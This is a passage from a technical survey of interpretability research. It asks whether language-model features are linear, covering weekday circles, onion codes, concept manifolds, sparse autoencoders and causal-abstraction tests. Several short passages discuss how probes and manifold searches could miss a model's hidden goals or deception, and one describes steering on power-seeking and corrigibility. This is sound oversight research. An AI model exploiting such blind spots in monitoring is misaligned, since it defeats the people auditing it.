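A model could represent the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding three days is a turn of about 154 degrees, which takes Monday to Thursday. The same turn takes Friday, at about 206 degrees, to 360 degrees, which is Monday. A model that computed this way would need no special rule for the end of the week.

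A linear probe can still pick out each day. A probe for Monday projects each point onto the direction (1, 0). Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other four days score below zero, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Rotating the direction to point at another day gives an equally good probe for that day. The success of all seven probes doesn't show that the days lie on a circle, because the probes would work just as well if the model represented the days along seven perpendicular directions. A researcher has to compare the days' activations with each other to find the circle.

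Someone who wants to keep features one-dimensional could also reply that the model has two such features, "cosine of the weekday" and "sine of the weekday", because each coordinate of the circle can be read along a single direction. These are exotic features of the kind that Elhage and colleagues mentioned. To rule out this reply, we need a reason to treat the two coordinates as one feature.

### Features that do not split

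Engels and colleagues tried to supply that reason. They define a multidimensional feature as a function that gives each input in some set a list of numbers. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, the list splits into two parts in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, as in their example of latitude and longitude. Or one part may be zero for some share of the inputs, which then form a separate group with fewer dimensions, as when each breed of dog has its own axis and any one text uses only one of them. A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible.

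The cosine and sine of the weekday aren't independent, since the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1. The other condition is harder to rule out, because a straight line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of the seven points, and those two points need only one dimension. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes seven exact points reducible.

Real activations are scattered around such points, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict definition with two scores. The first is the smallest statistical dependence between the coordinates under any rotation. The second is the largest share of activations that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. The researchers acknowledge that this makes irreducibility a matter of degree, and possibly subjective. The scores can be used to rank candidates, but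 without a cut-off they can't be used to refute the claim that a particular feature is irreducible.

### Finding the circles and moving points around them

A sparse autoencoder tends to represent a circle in a recognisable way, using more than two dictionary entries that point to different parts of it. Two entries would be enough to span the plane, but most points would then need both, and training penalises the use of many entries at once. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes.

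In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. When they ranked 1,000 groups by a combination of the two scores, the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They did not know why so few of the other groups had a shape they could interpret.

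To find out whether models use the circles, they asked 49 questions about days, such as which day is two days from Monday, and 144 about months.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 of the day questions and 12 of the month questions right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't use them for this task. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a position on a circle. They then moved that position to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

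They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. After the change at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored on average 2.58 logits higher than the original one, or odds of about 13 to 1. With the plane they had found using the sparse autoencoder, the difference was 2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1. At layer 6, that plane still produced a difference of 2.32, whereas the circle they had fitted directly at layer 8 had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the plane is more than a product of fitting a circle to a few dozen questions.

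### The circle does not show how the model adds

These interventions show that later layers use the circle to determine which day the question is about. They don't test whether the model then adds three days by rotating the circle 154 degrees, because changing the starting day would change the answer under any correct method of addition.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested how Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model above, answers questions such as which month is six months after August. If the model rotated around a twelve-month circle, it would reach February directly. If it used ordinary addition, it would first compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

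The two hypotheses predict different results when a researcher transplants the model's intermediate result into a plain addition problem. Feucht and colleagues did this at layer 18, and transplanting from the question about August made the model output 14. In trials with months, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time and never output a month. That figure includes cases where it output 114 instead of 14, which they could only partly explain. They also did the reverse, transplanting from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model answered "February". The circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

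The model does use circles for the intermediate sum, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic rather than a calendar. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, so other models may rotate the circle. But a researcher who inferred this model's algorithm from the shape of its activations would have been wrong.

### Olah drops "one-dimensional"

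Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, responded to the circles in July 2024, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the original definition of a linear representation had confused two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He dropped the first claim and kept two conditions from the second:

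- Features combine by addition.
- Scaling a feature changes only its intensity.

Suppose a model represents Tuesday as (0.62, 0.78, 0) and happiness as (0, 0, 1). A text about a happy Tuesday should then produce their sum, (0.62, 0.78, 1). Doubling Tuesday's part gives (1.24, 1.56, 1), which should represent the same day more strongly. Every point on the ray from the origin through Tuesday represents Tuesday at a different intensity, and a different day requires a different angle.

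The weekday circle appears to fit this description. When Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation to positions throughout the plane, the angle determined which day the model worked from. In GPT-2, they found that the main variation within the group was an intensity that set the circle's radius, so the overall shape resembled a cone. They accepted Olah's distinction and now describe the circles as linear in that each lies in a small flat subspace. They also added "One-Dimensionally" to their title, which was originally *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*.

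Researchers still disagree about whether a "linear" feature must be one-dimensional. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider the circles compatible with linearity, because an invertible linear change of coordinates turns planes into planes just as it turns lines into lines. In their survey, Lee, Canby and colleagues count the circles as counterexamples to strong linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites the weekday circle as non-linear but also describes Olah's version as a relaxation of the strongest form. These disagreements are about the definition, not the activations, so a report that a model's features are all linear is ambiguous unless its author says which definition applies.

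Olah defended changing definitions as research proceeds and recommended Lakatos's book on the subject, *Proofs and Refutations*. By Lakatos's test, dropping a requirement adds no content. The revised hypothesis is still worth testing if its two remaining conditions could fail. Olah wrote that if they did fail, "it's back to the drawing board".

### A ring or seven spokes

Olah's definition allows features of several dimensions, but it doesn't determine when to count something as one such feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional features. He suggested continuity as a clue. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature.

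Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined this effect more closely in Llama-3.1-8B, using 22 clock times. If the space between two days represented the time of day, the hours of a Monday would spread over about 51 degrees. But the largest shift from the day's usual position was 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

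They also checked whether the model used these small shifts. With sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation halfway towards the next or previous day, and the predicted hour changed by about a minute at most. Moving it equally far in another direction, the difference between late and early texts, changed the predicted hour by between one and two hours, so the model evidently represents the time of day somewhere else.

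Another experiment bears on Olah's second condition. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that divided confidence between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the ring were continuous, an even split might produce an activation between the two days. Instead, the activation stayed close to one day's ray and moved towards the centre, with an average radius 21 to 27 percent smaller than when the sentence expressed full confidence in one day. The second condition predicts this if the model represents confidence in a day as the intensity of that day's feature. The result supports the condition because the activations could have moved around the ring instead.

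It also weakens the case for a two-dimensional feature. If only seven rays are meaningful, the circle could be seven one-dimensional features. They would be an unusual set, because superposition normally relies on nearly perpendicular directions and neighbouring days are only about 51 degrees apart. Treating the days as seven separate features also doesn't explain why they appear in calendar order, although Gupta and colleagues note that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements. They caution that weekdays may look especially discrete because there are only seven, and that a concept such as colour may behave differently.

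### The onion

The two conditions rule out a code in which the size of a vector carries information of its own. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports finding such a code in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary, called its state. These networks had to read up to nine random symbols, chosen from 30, and then repeat them in order.

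The code is easiest to see with two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Suppose the network adds the first symbol to its state at full size and the second at one tenth of that size. Direction then shows which symbol it is, and magnitude shows its position:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

To decode the state (1, 0.1), the network identifies A as the first symbol because A has the larger coordinate. It then subtracts A at full size, which leaves (0, 0.1), so the second symbol is B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

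A linear probe can't reliably read the second symbol from these four states. They lie on a straight line, and the second symbol along it is A, B, A, B in order. A linear probe can change its answer only once along a line, so it misclassifies at least one of the four.

The onion satisfies Olah's first condition, since the state is a sum. It violates the second, because shrinking A to a tenth of its size moves it from first place to second rather than making it fainter. One could redefine the feature as "amount of A, weighted by position", which varies along a single direction. But different amounts represent different sequences in the network, so the redefined feature meets the second condition only if "intensity" can include the content of the sequence. Olah didn't define intensity precisely enough to settle every such case. Latitude, for example, usually counts as a linear feature, although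 scaling it gives a different latitude. He also wasn't confident that his definitions would last.

### Evidence for the onion

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, a flat region of one or more dimensions within the network's state. They searched for these subspaces, replaced the contents of some of them, and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with the corresponding changes. When this failed for the smaller networks, whose states had fewer dimensions, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. They later tested the onion hypothesis by subtracting the old symbol's vector and adding the new one's, both scaled to suit the position.

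| Successful edits (%) | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair of symbols | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion edit also works in the largest networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success isn't enough to show that a network uses an onion representation. The case for onion representations depends on the failure of both linear edits in the two smallest networks, which repeated at least 95 percent of sequences correctly and so must have stored them somehow. To test whether the search method was at fault, Csordás and colleagues trained equally small networks that did not receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence. The method found linear subspaces in those networks, so small size alone doesn't make it fail.

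The onion seems to arise from the way the networks' internal gates close. These gates control how much of each new symbol enters the state. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates closed gradually and together, so later symbols entered at smaller scales. In one with 1,024 dimensions, different gates closed sharply at different times, which gave each position its own part of the state. The smaller network may have lacked space for this, since separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions would mean 270 directions, whereas an onion needs only 30.

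Olah's version of linearity therefore has at least one counterexample, but it comes from a small network with an artificial task. An onion representation suits a sequence that the network outputs in order, but it gives no direct access to an item in the middle. Csordás and colleagues did not test any large language models, but they suspect that such models could also benefit from this kind of compression because the models have many more features than dimensions.

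### Looking for a non-linear variable in a language model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that no one had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. A causal variable is a quantity in a proposed algorithm, such as the sum in the calendar questions. A researcher can change it inside the network, and the output then changes as the algorithm predicts. The onion, which they mention, doesn't contradict their claim because it comes from a small recurrent network. They describe the weekday circle as a linear feature with several dimensions.

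A later candidate counts as an exception only if there is evidence that the model uses the representation and that no linear subspace would serve equally well. No later candidate clearly meets both conditions. Lee, Canby and colleagues list spirals for numbers among the non-linear representations. But Feucht and colleagues used linear probes for sines and cosines both to read the periodic parts of such representations and to change the model's answers. A curved arrangement of numbers can therefore still be linear in Olah's sense.

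*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) compares methods for locating causal variables in language models. A method that allowed non-linear maps scored a few points higher than a linear one in several comparisons. This is weak evidence for a non-linear variable, because a flexible map can fit so much. The paper also calls for further validation that the learned features are variables the model uses.

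*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) checks for an onion-like code in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It tests whether certain attention heads encode a word's distance from the start of the text in the size of their output. The result was negative, with a correlation between size and position of at most 0.31 in either direction. The heads instead represented position as a smooth curve in two dimensions. This result covers only a few heads and one kind of information.

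The lack of a confirmed case would mean more if researchers had searched widely for one. Geiger and colleagues point out that many studies, on subjects from arithmetic to truthfulness, are based on the assumption that linear maps will reveal the relevant variables.

An auditor who relies on the same assumption could miss information that a model has and uses. Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to read whole sequences from the final state of their 64-dimensional networks. A linear probe and an ordinary non-linear probe both failed, even though the networks could repeat 97 percent of the sequences. A probe designed to decode the layered representation recovered 98 percent of them, but building it required knowing what kind of code to look for.

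## Curved surfaces instead of directions

The weekday circle and the onion are both exceptions to the idea that each feature has one direction. A broader revision replaces directions with manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces such as circles, helices or bent sheets. It claims that the activations for one concept lie on one manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a general model of activations and asked whether sparse autoencoders can find such shapes.

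### A sum of points

In this model each concept has its own manifold, and any one text involves only a few of them. The activation is the sum of one point from each manifold involved:

activation = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here m₁ is a position on the first manifold, such as an hour on a clock face, and f₁ is the function that places that position in activation space. Suppose a layer with four dimensions stores the hour on a circle in its first two coordinates and a person's age on a curve in the other two, at (a, a²), where a is the age divided by 100. If 12 o'clock is at (1, 0, 0, 0), then 3 o'clock is a quarter turn away at (0, 1, 0, 0). The age 50 is at (0, 0, 0.5, 0.25). A text that mentions 3 o'clock and the age 50 produces the sum of their vectors, (0, 1, 0.5, 0.25).

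If age lay at (0, 0, a, 0) instead, its contribution would be a × (0, 0, 1, 0), a strength multiplied by a fixed direction. Such a manifold is a ray, a straight line starting at the origin. When every manifold is a ray, the formula becomes the one Elhage and colleagues proposed, so the older hypothesis is a special case of a much broader one. The new model also drops Olah's condition that scaling a feature changes only its intensity, so it allows the onion.

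Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a case they can analyse exactly, without claiming that networks satisfy it. They describe the word "manifold" as partly a convention and partly a hope.

### Shapes in Llama 3.1 8B

To look for such shapes, they took sentences that differed in one value, such as the age in "They are 40 years old", ran them through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations at layer 19. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The days of the week formed a circle and calendar years a helix. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. They call the shape for age and temperature a "line", which could mean a bent curve with two ends or a nearly straight one. A single direction would describe a nearly straight one well enough.

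They also changed the activations. For temperature, they sorted the values into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved the activation in small steps from each average to the next. As they did so, the model's continuation of "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is" shifted smoothly through words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot". This is good evidence that later layers use the position, but it isn't evidence for curvature, because each move between neighbouring averages was a straight line.

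### Capture, tiling and dilution

In principle, a sparse autoencoder needs only two perpendicular dictionary entries to represent a circle. If a fixed offset keeps both coefficients positive, these entries can rebuild every point, and their coefficients trace out the circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, meaning that a small, fixed group of entries rebuilds the whole manifold, with no more entries than the number of dimensions the manifold spans.

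For a manifold that spans k dimensions, a proven sufficient condition is that the dictionary contains k entries spanning the same space, the reconstruction error is low, and no two dictionary entries have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle the limit is 1/3, so every pair of entries must be more than about 70 degrees apart. The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active entries, which a trained autoencoder only approximates.

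The alternative is tiling, in which different entries cover different parts of the manifold. In shattering, the cleanest case, one entry responds to Monday and another to Tuesday, and they rarely fire together. In dilution, which is messier, many overlapping entries respond to each point, and no small group of entries accounts for the whole manifold.

To see when each of these happens, they built artificial activations with 128 dimensions from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained autoencoders with 512 entries and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active entries. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared entries, and with many more, the representation became diluted. Even at the best setting, four active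 entries can't have captured most of the manifolds completely, because four manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average.

On real activations from Llama, five types of autoencoder with 32,768 or 65,536 entries all needed many more entries than a manifold has dimensions, which puts them in the diluted regime. For calendar years, some entries fired on years with the same last digit and others followed the decade, so someone reading the entries one at a time would not find a timeline.

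Bhalla and colleagues think dilution may explain several disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. But capture, shattering and dilution together cover nearly every way a dictionary could divide up a manifold, so the outcome shows how the dictionary behaves and can't count against the claim that the manifold exists.

### What the model rules out

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve. If we placed points for the seven weekdays at random in 4,096 dimensions, a smooth curve could still pass through them in calendar order, or in alphabetical order. The same is true of a million recorded activations. Saying only that a concept's activations lie on a manifold therefore rules out no possible set of recorded activations.

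Because the formula uses addition, if hour and age have separate manifolds, changing 12 o'clock to 3 o'clock must shift the activation by the same amount at every age, which in the example is (−1, 1, 0, 0). If an experiment found that the shift depends on age, a defender could make the model fit by merging the two manifolds into a single surface with a point for every combination of hour and age, unless someone had fixed the number of dimensions beforehand.

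A smooth curve in a plot is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of data generated from hidden variables, the results of principal component analysis cluster around a manifold. The analysis can also produce sine waves that are not in the data, for instance when the data merely vary smoothly over time. Shinn reported these "phantom oscillations" in 2023, and *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes them. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warned neuroscientists that simple-looking patterns from this kind of analysis can mislead. A researcher who reports a helix in a language model needs to compare it with a baseline of equally smooth data that contains no helix.

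Fixing the dimension in advance makes the claim testable. Seven points can span up to six dimensions, so the claim that the weekdays need only two could be false. Predicting held-out values is a stricter test. A researcher could fit a curve to the even ages, use it to predict the activation for 41, and compare the error with that of a straight line. The clock-time experiment by Gupta and colleagues was in effect such a test of the weekday circle, and the circle predicted poorly, since times late on Monday hardly shifted towards Tuesday. The claim is also testable if it implies that moving an activation along the curve will work better than moving it in a straight line.

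### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran that comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's natural outputs, the probabilities it gave each possible answer. Then they moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve.

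| Concept | Distance from natural outputs, along the curve | Distance, straight across |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. If the days lay on a perfect circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass near the centre (at 22 percent of the radius), where natural activations rarely occur.

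Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the outputs, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve, without requiring those activations to lie on the fitted curve. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight path. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 against 0.24. The backward search gives the more impressive result because it could have found a quite different path.

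The experiments count against treating each of these concepts as a single straight line. They give weaker evidence that the curves are smooth, because a chain of short straight steps would pass through the average for every day in between, just as the fitted curve does. On a perfect weekday circle, the chain is always within about 10 percent of the radius of the curve, so it might well have performed nearly as well. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when the model's output is a whole probability distribution over numbers, but it too compares them with a single straight direction.

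### Predicting the shape from text

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape for words that mark a position in time or space before looking for it, so the shape was not chosen to fit the results. The derivation starts from a symmetry in ordinary text. How often two months appear near each other, adjusted for how common each is, depends almost entirely on the gap between them, so the adjusted rate for January and March is roughly the same as for June and August.

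Word embeddings trained on such counts store the strongest patterns in the table of co-occurrences. If each entry in the table depends only on the gap, and the gap wraps around at the end of the year, those patterns are always sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair completes one cycle per year, and together they place the months on a circle. Faster waves complete two, three or more cycles and add ripples in further dimensions. If the association between words fades exponentially with the gap, the wave with n cycles has an amplitude proportional to

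√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ says how slowly the association fades.

Karkada and colleagues fit σ to the data, but whatever its value, the formula requires the two-cycle wave to be at least half as large as the one-cycle wave. A perfect circle without ripples would therefore contradict the formula, given many evenly spaced words and an embedding with enough dimensions. For historical years, which do not wrap around, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve. It also predicts that when a linear probe recovers a year from the first r components, its squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia agreed with both predictions.

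The waves alone would not be convincing, since phantom oscillations also have a different frequency in each component, with the slowest ones largest. Karkada and colleagues ran a better test by deleting every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Karkada and colleagues explain this by the many other words that have a season. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. Plots of manifolds usually lack this kind of baseline.

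The proofs cover only word embeddings, although the predicted shapes also closely matched activations in large language models. Knowing where a shape comes from also doesn't show how a model uses it. Text statistics explain the month circle well, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds months by ordinary arithmetic.

### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to decide where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, the line is 42 characters long, the limit is 50, and the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needs ten more. The model has to predict a line break, although its input doesn't include line or word lengths.

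A linear probe recovered the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, so the count is linearly readable by the survey's definition. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, with 95 percent of their variance in six of a possible 149 dimensions. Ten dictionary entries tiled the curve, each responding to a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Dictionaries of other sizes divided it into very similar ranges, so this tiling was less arbitrary than the diluted tilings in Llama.

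The curve explains how the model can compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two quantities by multiplying their representations. If both lay on the same straight line, the product would grow as either number grew, and wouldn't peak when they nearly matched. On a curve, the head can rotate the count to line up with a slightly larger width, so the product peaks when only a few characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found a head that does this. They then correctly predicted that the model would need other heads with different offsets, because a single head's output doesn't curve enough to distinguish, say, 5 remaining characters from 17.

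Interventions supported this account. Replacing the count within the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line, and deleting those dimensions had a large effect only where a line break was due. The researchers also noticed that some of the counting heads respond to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes. They expected it to disrupt the count in ordinary prose, and it did. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried left the line break as the top prediction, and the few that substantially disrupted it were mostly similar code symbols.

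T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. The signal was much weaker in GPT-2, which predicted the line breaks correctly less than 20 percent of the time, so the curve seems to accompany the ability to predict them. In the three stronger models for which T-Tech measured the period, the curve completed one turn about every 155 positions. That period may come from the dataset rather than the models, because T-Tech wrapped all its text at 150 characters, and smooth data of any kind tend to produce a slow wave about as long as the range examined. Repeating the analysis with 80-character lines would test this.

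### Concepts with no known order

In all these cases the researchers knew the order of the values before they fitted the curve, but there is no agreed scale for deception or hidden objectives. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have not yet tested concepts such as refusal and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user). They also say that a method that doesn't need a known order would make their approach much more widely useful.

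*Curveball Steering* (2026) studies behaviours closer to those an auditor would want to examine. It applies a curved steering method to power-seeking and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) in a small Llama model, and finds that the method helps most where the activations are most curved. However, the best local steering directions for these behaviours tended to cluster, which would also happen if "power-seeking" were a label for several separate features, each with its own direction.

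Bhalla and colleagues searched for manifolds without knowing what to look for, by grouping dictionary entries that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. Their method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. It worked better than grouping entries by how similar their directions are, which is how Engels and colleagues found the circles. But they call such searches unreliable, because in a diluted dictionary the same entries take part in several patterns. An auditor who ran this search and found no manifold for a dangerous goal would therefore have little reason to conclude that the model had none.

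## What is left when any mapping is allowed

The revisions so far have let features take more shapes, from straight directions to circles and then to any smooth surface. A researcher could go further and assume no shape at all, by training a flexible function to find a variable however the network stores it. Interventions would then have to separate true claims from false ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, July 2025) showed that interventions can't do this alone. If the function can be anything, a network that solves a task will pass the intervention test for practically any algorithm that solves the same task.

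### Swapping part of a computation

The test belongs to causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes cause and effect inside a more complicated system. For example, a network might see two pairs of objects and have to answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If the left pair is two circles and the right pair is a square and a star, it gets "match" and "no match", so it answers "no".

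A researcher can replace the result of one step in this algorithm with the result from another input. Suppose the other input has a moon and a cross on the left, which don't match. Copying that result into the run on the circles gives "no match" on both sides, so the algorithm now outputs "yes".

To make the same change in the network, the researcher needs an alignment map. This is a function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, in which certain positions stand for "the left pair match". The researcher then:

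1. runs the network on both inputs and applies the map to both activations at one layer;
2. copies the numbers in those positions from the moon input to the circle input;
3. reverses the map to get an ordinary activation;
4. lets the network finish its run from there.

If the network answers "yes", the swap agrees with the algorithm. The share of swaps that agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task. Researchers usually train the map to maximize this accuracy, then measure the accuracy on new swaps.

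Sometimes the map can leave the activations unchanged. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues describe, one neuron holds x₁ − x₂ and another holds x₂ − x₁, with negative values set to zero. Their values are equal only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so together the neurons represent "the left pair match". Trained networks rarely represent variables this simply. In networks that had learned the equality task, researchers couldn't find the variables in separate groups of neurons, but they found them after rotating the activation space. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

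### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map doesn't have to be linear. They proved that for any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five assumptions, there is an invertible alignment map under which every swap agrees with the algorithm. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another, as with texts.
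2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Language models can easily meet most of these assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The third can fail because some language models have words they can never output, but this seems to be rare. The theorem needs the fifth because the map only has an effect when the researcher swaps something. Without a swap, applying the map and then reversing it restores the original activation,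 so the network gives its own answer, which has to be right.

### A toy network with four inputs

A toy network shows how the proof works. Its inputs are AA, AB, BA and BB, and its task is to classify whether the two letters match. One layer has two numbers, and the network outputs "yes" whenever the first is positive.

| Input | Activation | Answer | Code under the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (1, 0.1) | yes | (1, 1) |
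| AB | (−1, 0.2) | no | (2, 2) |
| BA | (−1, 0.3) | no | (3, 3) |
| BB | (1, 0.4) | yes | (4, 4) |

By this layer the network has already computed the answer. The other number distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on what follows. An algorithm we can call "copy-first" doesn't fit this layer at all. It stores the first letter in a variable, then compares the variable with the second letter.

The map gives each input a code number and writes it twice, as the last column shows. The first position stands for the algorithm's variable. Copying the variable from BA into the run on AB produces the code (3, 2), which doesn't belong to any input, so whoever builds the map can choose which activation it stands for. The code also identifies both inputs, so the builder can work out what copy-first would answer. The first letter of BA and the second letter of AB are both B, so the algorithm answers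 "yes". The builder assigns (3, 2) to an unused activation with a positive first number, such as (1, 0.32). When the researcher reverses the map, the network receives that activation and answers "yes", as copy-first predicts.

Four of the 16 codes belong to real inputs, and the builder fills in the other 12 in the same way. A rival algorithm, "copy-second", stores the second letter and compares it with the first. If the variable comes from AA and the run is on AB, copy-first answers "no" and copy-second answers "yes". The builder can assign the code (1, 2) to (−1, 0.12) to match copy-first, or to (1, 0.12) to match copy-second. The network can therefore pass the test perfectly for both algorithms, because the builder can make a map that follows either one.

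The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Countably many inputs and swaps use up only countably many activations, while uncountably many activations give each answer, so there are always unused ones to choose from. No input produces any of the activations chosen for new codes. In a network that really stored the two letters separately, by contrast, replacing the A in AB with the B from BA would give the same activation that the input BB produces.

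### Training the maps

A map may exist even if no one can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data. They compared the identity map, which leaves activations unchanged, with linear maps (rotations and reflections) and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. The first network they studied had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the equality task with over 99 percent accuracy. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others.

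The identity map generally did worst. Linear maps did well in the early layers, but their scores dropped substantially in the third, both for the algorithm that checks each pair and for a shorter one that stores only the left pair's result. A researcher might conclude from these scores that the network represents the separate results early on and then merges them. The non-linear map scored close to 100 percent at every layer, so it showed no such drop.

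The most complex map still scored over 80 percent on the same kind of network before any training, when its weights were random. Simpler maps gradually reached higher scores as training proceeded.

The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task and the task's objects are lists of real numbers, which aren't countable. The toy network suggests a possible explanation. The score counts only swaps, and every swap passes through the map. If the activations still contain enough information about both inputs, a flexible map can compute the answer itself and produce an activation that makes the network output it.

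### Juana, Kristi and the untrained language models

The next experiment used Pythia language models on a task called indirect object identification. After text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

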